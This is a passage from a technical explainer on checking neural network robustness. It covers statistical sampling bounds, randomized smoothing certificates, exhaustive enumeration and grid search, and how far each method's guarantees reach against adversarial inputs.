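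The 95% refers to how often the procedure gives a true statement. On network A, where the share is 10%, thirty random points all miss the failing stretch in about 4% of runs (0.9³⁰). In those runs, the evaluator calculates an upper limit of 9.5%, which is below the true 10%. The procedure allows such errors in up to 5% of runs.

The bound requires independent draws from the stated distribution and a sample size fixed in advance. It applies to one image at a time. If an evaluator makes a statement with 95% confidence about each of 1,000 test images, up to 50 of the statements may be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 at once, the evaluator can allow each statement an error probability of 0.00005, which takes 986 clean points per image instead of about 300.

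The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so 300 points give the same bound for network A as for a network that takes a colour photograph as its 150,528 inputs. Random restarts can become very unlikely to succeed as the number of inputs grows, because they have to find the failing part of the region, while sampling only has to limit its size.

### Why a tiny share still leaves room for an adversary

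In many dimensions, choosing a point as an adversary does is far more effective than drawing one at random. Take the weighted sum of 150,528 inputs from the linearity argument, with weights of equal magnitude, and suppose a tenth of the largest possible drop in the score is enough for a misclassification. The adversary can then cause one by changing each input by only a tenth of the radius. But if each input changes by a random amount within the radius, the increases and decreases almost cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, puts the probability of a misclassification below e^(−n/200) for n inputs, which here is less than 10⁻³²⁶. No feasible number of random samples would find a counterexample, while a single FGSM step finds one.

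The share of inputs that fail can be exactly zero even when a counterexample exists. In the earlier example with k = 10, the only counterexample is the tie at x = 0.7, and a single point has zero length.

The share of inputs that are counterexamples is the right measure when inputs vary by chance, for example through sensor noise. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether failures are rare enough to put the car on the road. They acknowledge that their method may not suit cases with an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

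### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling needs about 3/p clean points to show that a share is below p, which is too expensive when p is, say, 10⁻¹⁵. Webb and his co-authors use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For a uniform distribution and their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the region and compute the margin at each.
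2. Keep the tenth of the points with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the surviving points at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the region at or below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2, multiplying the estimate by 0.1 each round. Once a tenth or more of the points have a margin of zero or less, multiply by their actual share and stop.

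With k = 10.01, the example network's margin is just below zero on about 0.0002 of the interval. The first three levels are about 0.50, 0.049 and 0.004. The points then cover a stretch of length 0.001, and about 20% of them fail, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002. A plain sample of 300 points would contain no failures 94% of the time.

On network B, which has no counterexample, the levels are about 0.6, 0.24, 0.204 and so on. They approach the lowest margin of 0.2 but never reach zero, so the search would run forever. Webb and his co-authors therefore stop the search when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, and return an estimate of zero. With a threshold of one in a million, the search on B stops after seven rounds.

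One test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 questions about the network, finding counterexamples for 172. Ten billion plain samples per question found no counterexample for eight of the 172. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and returned a failing share of zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. For the eight questions that plain sampling missed, the bound from ten billion clean samples would have correctly put the failing share below about 3 in 10¹⁰, even though counterexamples existed.

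#### What the estimate assumes

A positive estimate proves that a counterexample exists, because the search must have found one to produce it. In theory, the estimated share is correct on average if the points at each level are a perfect random sample of that part of the region and the margins vary continuously, without many ties.

The first assumption holds only approximately, because the copies start in the same places and take a limited number of steps. Webb and his co-authors needed more steps on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which has about a quarter as many inputs. The estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare, including on a network with about two million parameters. But this is little evidence that the estimates are accurate for failures too rare for plain sampling to find. Suppose a region has a wide, shallow dip where the margin stays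 positive and a narrow, deep one where it doesn't. If none of the first 10,000 points land in the narrow dip, the survivors gather in the wide one, and small steps may never move them to the narrow one. In that case, the search returns zero although counterexamples exist.

If a network were flat except for a dip filling a thousandth of the interval, about 99% of the points in the "lowest" tenth would be tied at a margin of exactly 1. The method couldn't distinguish the tied points that were closer to the dip from those farther away.

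An estimate of zero is therefore weaker than a confidence bound from clean samples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) decided against using the technique in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* because it appeared to lack formal guarantees that hold with high probability.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and his co-authors use plain random samples to prove a result about every point within a radius, but the result applies to a smoothed classifier, not the original network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number and returns the class that the original network is most likely to give the noisy input.

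Suppose the original network gives its top class with probability p, and p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then returns that class at every point within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and 2.33 for 0.99. The full theorem uses the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, p₁ and p₂, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). In the worst case, p₂ = 1 − p₁. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) = −Φ⁻¹(p₁), substituting this value gives the shorter formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

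The proof bounds how much the probability p can fall when the input moves by a distance d. The distribution of noisy copies moves by the same distance, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ. The probability falls most if the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other network with the same p can have a larger drop, so the guarantee holds whatever the network's structure.

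#### From noisy copies to a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and his co-authors first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 new copies to bound its probability. The second batch has to be new because reusing the first would tend to overestimate the probability of a class that did well in it by chance.

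Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. This is an L2 radius, and the L∞ radius it guarantees is much smaller. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the guarantee covers changing every input number at once by only 0.0015, less than half of one 8-bit step.

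If all n copies get the same label, the bound on p is α^(1/n), as in the clean-sample formula, where α is the allowed probability of error. With α = 0.001, 1,000 unanimous copies give a radius of about 2.5σ, and 100,000 give about 3.8σ. A hundred times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by only about half.

Cohen and his co-authors applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified 500 test images. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

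| L2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at that radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy, even with the original networks trained on noisy images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

#### What the guarantee covers

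The guarantee covers every point within R of the input, including those an adversary would choose, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. With σ = 0.2, a noisy copy of 0.3 lands in network A's failing stretch with probability 0.028, so p is 0.972 and R is about 0.38. The guaranteed range around 0.3 therefore includes 0.68, which network A misclassifies. The smoothed classifier gets 0.68 right because most noisy copies of 0.68 fall outside the failing stretch. An evaluator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys network A without the noise has no guarantee.

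The certificate can also be false, with a probability of at most α, which the evaluator chooses. If α is 0.1% per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. The method is therefore not strictly sound, but the evaluator can make errors as rare as desired by lowering α.

In practice, the smoothed classifier must also estimate its answer from samples, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can make it abstain more often by moving the input, within R, to a point where the top class has only slightly more than half the vote.

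#### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on this theorem, partly because it applies to any classifier. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) uses it to measure the certified accuracy of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the functions on their connections instead of using a fixed function such as ReLU. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also states the guarantee for the smoothed version of a base classifier.

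Other researchers are working on the method's limitations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to compute certificates faster, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to replace the single noise level used for all inputs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) studies smoothing when only some inputs are feasible.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. The share of inputs that withstood an attack exceeded the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative bound from only 200 samples, which is plausible because 200 unanimous samples certify a radius of at most about 1.8σ with 99.9% confidence. But the researchers built the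 attack on a different model and transferred it, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. The two figures also have different denominators, because the share that withstood an attack leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong without one.

### SobolBox: sampling reported as proof

SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2025, used sampling to report that no counterexample existed. *SobolBox* (Das, 2026) describes how the program estimates a network's lowest and highest outputs. It evaluates the network on a Sobol sequence, whose points usually cover the region more evenly than random points do, and refines the most extreme results with a local optimizer. A constraint solver then checks whether any outputs between the estimated extremes would violate the property. If none would, SobolBox returns "unsat", the competition's term for a proof that no counterexample exists.

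This isn't a proof. If a network's output is 1 except in a narrow dip that every point misses, both estimated extremes are 1 and the program returns "unsat". The risk grows with the number of inputs. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) presented an earlier tool that used a similar method with 20 points per input. For a network with 30 inputs, that is 600 points in a region with more than a billion corners. The clean-sample bound doesn't apply either, because Sobol points are not independent random draws.

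The program's description in the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, openly calls its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless scored them like any other verifier's, with 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers counted SobolBox's penalties under two rules:

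| Set of questions | Penalties with zero tolerance | Penalties with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 21 | 403 |
| SAT ReLU (networks built from logical formulas) | 33 | 33 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 437 |

Under the zero-tolerance rule, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property when the organisers rerun it on their own machine. The other rule also accepts a counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The organisers added it because some counterexamples were valid on one kind of hardware but not on another (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). The looser rule turned 382 of SobolBox's accepted "unsat" answers on safeNLP into penalties, which accounts for the whole difference between 55 and 437.

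The penalty totals also include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so some penalties may not be false "unsat" answers. On SAT ReLU, SobolBox received no credit for any of the 50 questions without a counterexample, and its 33 penalties there could be of either kind.

For safeNLP, the higher count is probably closer to the truth. Even under zero tolerance, the organisers credited the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, with counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 questions and proofs for the other 433. They credited SobolBox with 795 correct "unsat" answers, so the two programs must have received credit for opposite answers on at least 362 questions. Four other verifiers found between 636 and 647 counterexamples each, so the errors are much more likely to be SobolBox's. Some of the disputed margins may be so close to zero that rounding decides the answer, but a sampling program cannot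 prove which side of zero they fall on.

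## Exhaustive search by enumerating inputs

The most direct way to rule out a counterexample is to run the network on every input in the region. If the region is finite and the evaluator checks all of it, the verdict is certain for those inputs. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the network works inside, but the number of inputs can make this impractical.

### How many inputs a region contains

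A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. Changing one pixel gives 784 × 255 = 199,920 different images. For two pixels there are 306,936 pairs and 255² ways to change each pair, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ images. An L∞ radius of 0.1 is 25.5 steps on the 8-bit scale, so each pixel can move up to 25 steps either way and take 51 values. That makes 51⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹³³⁹.

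| Allowed change | Number of images | Time at a million images per second |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, to any value | 2 × 10⁵ | 0.2 seconds |
| Two pixels, to any value | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 hours |
| Three pixels, to any value | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 42 years |
| Every pixel, by at most one step | 10³⁷⁴ | over 10³⁶⁰ years |
| Every pixel, by at most 25 steps | 10¹³³⁹ | over 10¹³²⁵ years |

The last row assumes that every pixel can get both lighter and darker. A black pixel can only get lighter, which leaves it 26 values, but even an entirely black image has 26⁷⁸⁴ neighbours, or about 10¹¹⁰⁹. Faster hardware might make it feasible to search three pixels exhaustively, but not all 784.

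In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) measure the size of a change by the number of pixels changed, known as the L0 norm. They prove that computing the safe radius, the distance from an input to its nearest counterexample, is NP-hard in this norm. For every set of t pixels, their method computes how far the network's confidence in its label can fall when only those pixels change. For 20 digit images, this takes 15,680 searches over the values of one pixel when t = 1, and would take about six million searches over two pixels each when t = 2. The results give lower and upper bounds on the safe radius, which tighten as the computation continues. The bounds are guaranteed to meet eventually, but this may take impractically long for a large network.

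### Transformations with few distinct results

The angle of a rotation can vary continuously, but the rotated image is a grid of whole-number pixel values, so many slightly different angles produce the same image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that uses this fact to find every distinct image a transformation can produce and run the network on each one.

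When an image is rotated, each pixel moves along a circle around the centre, and VeriVis rounds its new position to the nearest grid point. The resulting image changes only when some pixel crosses a line halfway between two grid points. VeriVis calculates the angle of every such crossing and tests one image for each interval between consecutive angles. A 299 by 299 pixel image rotated by up to 2 degrees in either direction has at most 95,496 of these angles. They are unevenly spaced, so testing the same number of equally spaced angles could miss some of the images.

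A brightness change adds the same whole number to every pixel value, so there are only 511 possible shifts, from −255 to 255, whatever the size of the image. For other transformations, the number of distinct images depends on the number of pixels n. It grows in proportion to n for blurring and for moving the image sideways or up and down, at most with n² for rotation and scaling, and at most with n³ for shearing in both directions. For a 299 by 299 image, n³ is about 7 × 10¹⁴, so the evaluator still has to restrict the range for some transformations. Combining transformations multiplies the counts, and small rotations together with all brightness shifts give up to 49 million images.

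Pei and colleagues tested twelve transformations on fifteen vision systems, including five commercial services that they could only query. VeriVis proved the property for about 31.7% of the test images on average and found thousands of violations on the rest. It found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods. An evaluator using gradient-based methods would reach a wrong verdict on an image if the methods missed every violation on it, but we can't infer how often that happened from a ratio of violation counts.

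The property is also weaker than a positive margin. For classifiers, a changed image passes if its top label is among the k labels that the network ranked highest for the original, whether or not the network classified the original correctly. The proof covers only images that this rotation procedure produces. Software that blends neighbouring pixels when it rotates, or a tilted camera, would produce images that VeriVis did not check.

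### Rounding the inputs

An evaluator can also make the region finite by changing the network. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a first step that rounds every input to one of a few fixed values. They apply this to networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks have five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, there are

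32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

possible input states. On a single processor core, running all of them took 0.384 seconds for a network with five hidden layers and 0.866 seconds for a larger one with seven. The resulting list of outputs is enough to check any number of rules about what the network should advise in which state.

For one safety rule, only 60 states were relevant, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses continuous ranges of inputs directly, took 0.6 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. The two programs solved different problems, however, because ReluVal analysed the network without rounding. Enumeration also runs the same program that would run on the aircraft, so the proof can't fail because of a difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the program's.

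Rounding makes the networks somewhat less accurate between the fixed values. The networks approximate a large lookup table of recommended actions, and they matched 96.87% and 98.54% of its entries. Rounding doesn't change those figures, because Jia and Rinard chose the fixed values to match the table's entries. For any other input, the network now gives its advice for the nearest entry. With 41 values over a full circle, rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. Jia and Rinard didn't measure how this affects flights. They rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice.

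A rounding step would also make network A robust. If the step moves every input to the nearest of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the values from the earlier sensor example, the network even classifies 0.66 correctly, because the step rounds it to 0.6. But the proof applies only if the network is deployed with the rounding step.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used rounding to search for counterexamples in the original system as well. They studied whole flights, in which the network gives new advice every second. Reasonable advice at each step doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Their search works backwards from near-collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other. At each step, it runs the network on all the rounded states that could have come one second earlier and keeps those in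 which the network's advice leads to the near-collision. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a dangerous flight.

A dangerous flight in the rounded system might be harmless in the original, so Bak and Tran rerun it from the same starting point without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this procedure ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a near-collision in the original. A safety proof for the rounded system does not extend to the original.

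On the full range of speeds, the search found a near-collision in the original system in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran restricted the network's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000, they found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, with the aircraft starting at different altitudes. In 150 million randomly simulated encounters, only about seven ended in a near-collision, all with the network's own aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less. Someone relying on these simulations could easily have concluded that faster aircraft were safe.

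### When a grid settles a continuum

Without a rounding step, a grid of tested points leaves gaps. An evaluator can close them with a Lipschitz constant, which is a cap on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the constant is L, and every point of the region lies within a distance r of some grid point, then

lowest margin in the region ≥ lowest margin on the grid − L·r.

Every input from 0 to 1 lies within 0.1 of a point on the earlier grid of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and networks A and B both have a margin of 1 at all six points. Network B's margin never changes faster than 8 per unit, so it is at least 1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.2 everywhere, and the six evaluations prove the network robust. Network A's margin can change by as much as 20 per unit, so its bound is 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1, which does not prove robustness. Both bounds happen to equal the true lowest margins, because the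 dip lies exactly halfway between 0.6 and 0.8.

The constant L has to be a true cap. If the evaluator estimated it from the six grid points, they would find no change between any two neighbours, conclude that L is 0, and "prove" network A robust. Calculating a cap from the network's weights is safe but usually gives too large a number. In the formula for the two example networks, the three ReLU terms have slopes of k, 2k and k. Their sum, 4k, is a valid cap, but for network B it is 32 instead of 8. With that constant, the six points are not enough to prove B robust either. A grid with spacing 0.01 still works, since 0.2 − 32 × 0.005 = 0.04, but it takes 101 evaluations.

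The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Six points per input make 6ᵈ grid points for d inputs, which is about 60 million for ten inputs and 10⁶¹⁰ for the 784 pixels of a small digit. This count assumes that L caps the change per unit of L∞ distance, where no point is more than half a grid step from the grid. If L refers to L2 distance, the farthest point is the centre of a grid cell, which is half the cell's diagonal from the grid. This distance is s√d/2 for a spacing s, or 14s for 784 inputs. Keeping every point within 0.1 of the grid then requires a spacing of about 0.007 and more than 10¹⁶⁸⁰ grid points. Lipschitz grids are therefore practical only for networks with a few inputs.

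### Searching outwards from the image

Huang and colleagues say their method is guaranteed to find an adversarial example, if one exists, for a given region and family of changes. Their tool, DLV, starts at the image and follows every possible sequence of small changes until the changed image leaves the region. It doesn't use a Lipschitz constant.

They call a single step a manipulation. In their experiments, a manipulation raises or lowers some of the values by a fixed amount. A ladder is a sequence of points that starts at the image. Each later point results from applying a manipulation to the one before, and the ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. The search is exhaustive if its ladders are both complete and covering. They are complete if the search tries every available manipulation at every point. Each manipulation spans a box between its start and end points, and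 the ladders are covering if these boxes together fill the region. The network is "safe with respect to the manipulations" if its label never changes along any ladder.

Safety with respect to manipulations is weaker than having no counterexample. For network A, ladders that start at 0.3 and move up or down in steps of 0.3 visit 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the network classifies all four points correctly. The boxes between these points and the next ones outside the region cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Network A is therefore safe with respect to these manipulations, although it fails on a tenth of the interval.

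By Theorem 2 of the paper, safety with respect to the manipulations implies that the region contains no counterexample if every manipulation is minimal. A manipulation is minimal if no smaller step within its box leads to a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. The step from 0.6 to 0.9 isn't minimal, because it passes over 0.7. If the evaluator halves the steps to 0.15, the ladder reaches 0.75, where the margin is zero, and the search finds a failure.

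An evaluator can't easily tell whether a step is minimal. To check, they would have to rule out a hidden change of label between its two ends, which is the original problem on a smaller piece of the region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations isn't practical. On 8-bit images, a step of one pixel level is as fine as possible because no values lie between neighbouring levels, so this check is unnecessary. But a search in such steps has to visit all 10¹³³⁹ images in the earlier example.

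#### Moving the search into the hidden layers

Huang and his co-authors try to refine the steps by repeating the search in deeper layers of the network, where it changes the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next one. The region in each layer must cover the region in the layer before it, and the steps must be fine enough that a chain of them can reproduce any step of the previous layer. If both conditions hold and the search in the deeper layer finds no change of label, the coarser search in the previous layer would find none either (Theorem 3 of the paper).

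A misclassified point in a hidden layer corresponds to an adversarial example only if some input in the original region produces it. DLV looks for such an input by working backwards through the layers, partly with a constraint solver, and discards the point if there is none.

Searching a deeper layer can find a class change that a coarse grid of inputs misses. In one example, a network with two inputs separates points above a curve from points below it. It has three hidden layers of 20 units each and is more than 99% accurate. The search region extends by 1 in each direction around the point (3.59, 1.11), and the manipulations move either coordinate, or both, by 1. This gives nine points, counting the starting point, and the network puts all nine in the same class even though the region includes points on the other side of the curve. DLV then selected two of the 20 units in the first hidden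 layer and varied their activations. One of the resulting points, mapped back to the input, had a different label. A finer grid of inputs would also have found the change, and with only two inputs it would have taken little computation.

#### Where the guarantee weakens

For image networks, the full search is far too large even in a hidden layer, so the DLV experiments use several shortcuts. One is to vary only the activations farthest from the layer's average. On a network for handwritten digits, DLV varied at most 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer. Each could go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same, which still leaves up to 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. For VGG16 the limit was 20,000 activations. DLV reported one street-sign image safe at that limit, but it searched the second layer, which has 3.2 million activations, so it left out more than 99% of them.

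DLV also divides the chosen activations into groups, called features, and searches each group separately, on the assumption that the groups are independent. With ten groups of ten activations and two choices for each activation, this reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁰⁰ to 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240. However, the search can miss a counterexample that requires particular changes in two groups at once.

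The refinement from layer to layer is also approximate. Exact refinement led to steps so small that the computation became impractical, so DLV accepts steps that come within a chosen distance of the required point. Finally, most of the image experiments used single-path search, which changes features one after another in a fixed order instead of trying all orders. Any adversarial example that DLV finds is still real, but DLV is no longer guaranteed to find one if one exists, so finding none is closer to a failed attack than to a proof that none exists.

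Huang and colleagues used 500 handwritten digits to compare DLV, running single-path search, with two attacks, FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA). FGSM is the single-step gradient attack. JSMA calculates how strongly each pixel affects the outputs and changes the most influential pixels first.

| Method and setting | Images with an adversarial example found | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
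|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 activations | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, up to 150 activations | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 activations | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixels, and both distances are evidently scaled by image size. JSMA did best, finding adversarial examples for almost every image with smaller changes than DLV needed. FGSM was the fastest, while DLV took one to two minutes per image.

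The three methods searched different regions. FGSM limits the change to each pixel, DLV limits the number of activations it may vary, and JSMA chooses pixels one by one. DLV failed on 47.7% of images with 75 activations. Those images may have had no adversarial example within that limit, or DLV may have missed one because it followed only a single path. The results in the table don't show which, so they compare DLV with other attacks but don't test its guarantee. On another image, DLV tried many paths instead of one and found an adversarial example closer to the original than JSMA's (an L2 distance of 0.14 versus 0.17).

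### The search as a game

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) replaces the assumption of minimal steps with a Lipschitz constant. It also computes two bounds on the safe radius instead of giving a single verdict.

The search covers an evenly spaced grid of inputs around the image. Suppose the nearest counterexample on the grid is at distance D, and every point of the region lies within r of a grid point. The true safe radius is at most D, because the grid counterexample is real. It is at least D − r if the spacing is small enough that every input within r of a grid point has the same label as that point. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, this requires the margin at every grid point to be at least L·r away from zero.

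On network A, a grid with spacing 0.1 meets this condition. The margin is 1 or −1 at every grid point, and L·r is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The nearest grid counterexample to 0.3 is 0.7, so the safe radius lies between 0.35 and 0.4. Its exact value is 0.35. But the grid meets the condition only because the edges of the failing stretch, at 0.65 and 0.75, lie exactly halfway between grid points. If a grid point were closer to an edge, its margin would be closer to zero and the condition would fail. A finer grid may not help, since it may also have a point close to an edge. In practice, Wu and co-authors fix a step size and assume that a suitable Lipschitz constant exists.

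They describe the search for the nearest grid counterexample as a two-player game. The first player chooses a feature, here a group of pixels, and the second raises or lowers one value in it by one step. They take turns until the image is misclassified or leaves the region. Both players try to reach a counterexample as close to the original as possible, so if they play perfectly, the final distance is D.

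Nobody can compute perfect play for a real image, so Wu and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on D instead. For the upper bound they use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random sequences of steps and samples more often from openings that have led to nearby counterexamples. The distance to the closest counterexample found so far is always a valid upper bound, and it falls whenever the search finds a closer one.

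A\* search computes the lower bound. It always continues from the point with the lowest rating, which is the point's distance from the original input plus an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate is the point's margin divided by L, and no counterexample can be closer to the point than that. On network A, starting from 0.3 with steps of 0.1, the rating is 1/20 = 0.05 at the start. It rises to 0.15 at 0.4, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 0.6, before the search reaches the counterexample at 0.7. Because the estimate is never too high, A\* can't pass over a nearer grid counterexample. Once it has explored everything up to a certain distance without finding one, that distance is a lower bound on D.

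Both bounds can only tighten, so an evaluator can stop at any time and report them. But for realistic images the gap between them is very wide. For one handwritten 4, the upper bound on the L2 safe radius was 2.84 and the lower bound was 0.012. The upper bound corresponds to turning about eight pixels from black to white, while the lower bound rules out little more than changing a single pixel by three 8-bit levels. Each round of the tree search took minutes, and the rounds of A\* went from minutes to hours as the tree grew. When Wu and colleagues fixed the amount of computation and let the search change more pixels, the gap widened, as their analysis predicts, because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They estimate that the full game tree has about 1000²⁰ positions for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for large photographs.

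The upper bounds are more useful in practice. In a test on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wu and his co-authors gave up the lower bound by inflating the estimate in A\* so that the search headed for likely counterexamples. The search changed 6.1 pixels of a digit on average, compared with 7.1 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 13.0 for DLV and 33.9 for JSMA. DLV did better than JSMA here, the reverse of the earlier result, probably because this test counted changed pixels and used different networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, the method of Ruan and colleagues changed the fewest pixels, 2.6 compared with 2.9 for the game-based search. Without the lower bound, though, the game-based search is a heuristic attack like the others and can be judged only by its results.

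### Greedy and exact search on discrete edits

Exhaustive search over a short list of edits can reveal whether a heuristic search is missing adversarial examples. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, compared the two kinds of search on a system without a neural network. In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs with the desired outputs, and the system looks for the simplest program that fits them. From "Ada Lovelace → Ada" and "Grace Hopper → Grace" it would infer "return the first word". If an attacker changes the second output to "Hopper", "return the first word" and "return the second word" each fit one example, and the system may choose the wrong program.

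Si and Zhang generated tasks in which one, two or three of the examples distinguish the right program from a wrong one. They let an attacker replace the outputs of one or two examples with alternatives from a short list. The exact search tried every combination. The greedy search made the most damaging single change first and then looked for the next. Beam search kept the 32 most damaging partial attacks at each stage instead of only one.

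| Examples that distinguish the programs | Changes allowed | Combinations | Exact search | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 30 of 30 tasks | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 153 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 210 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

With two changes allowed, an attack existed on all 60 tasks, and greedy search missed every one. The first change does no damage without the second, so greedy search has no basis for choosing it. PGD fails on network A's flat stretch for the same reason. An evaluator who ran only greedy search would have called all 60 tasks robust against two changes.

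Beam search found every attack that the exact search found, so the exact search wasn't needed to break these tasks. It did show that greedy search had failed and beam search hadn't, and that no single change from the list works when two or three examples distinguish the programs. That last result holds only for the list. The counts in the table are for three replacements per example, but an attacker could write infinitely many strings. On 66 tasks from a public collection, Si and Zhang found no successful attack using two changes from lists with only two replacements per example. With three changes from equally short lists, the attack succeeded on all 66.

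## Exhaustive search of a continuous region: solvers and branch and bound

A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, but if the network consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the inputs fall into finitely many groups according to which ReLUs they turn on. A ReLU is either off, with an output of 0, or on, passing its input through unchanged. Within a group, the network therefore computes only weighted sums, and the margin is a linear function of the input. Standard linear programming software can find the exact minimum of the margin over each group in one calculation.

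In networks A and B, the three ReLUs switch on at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four pieces:

| Piece | ReLUs that are on | Margin of network B | Lowest value, B | Lowest value, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.8 − 8x | 0.2 | −1 |
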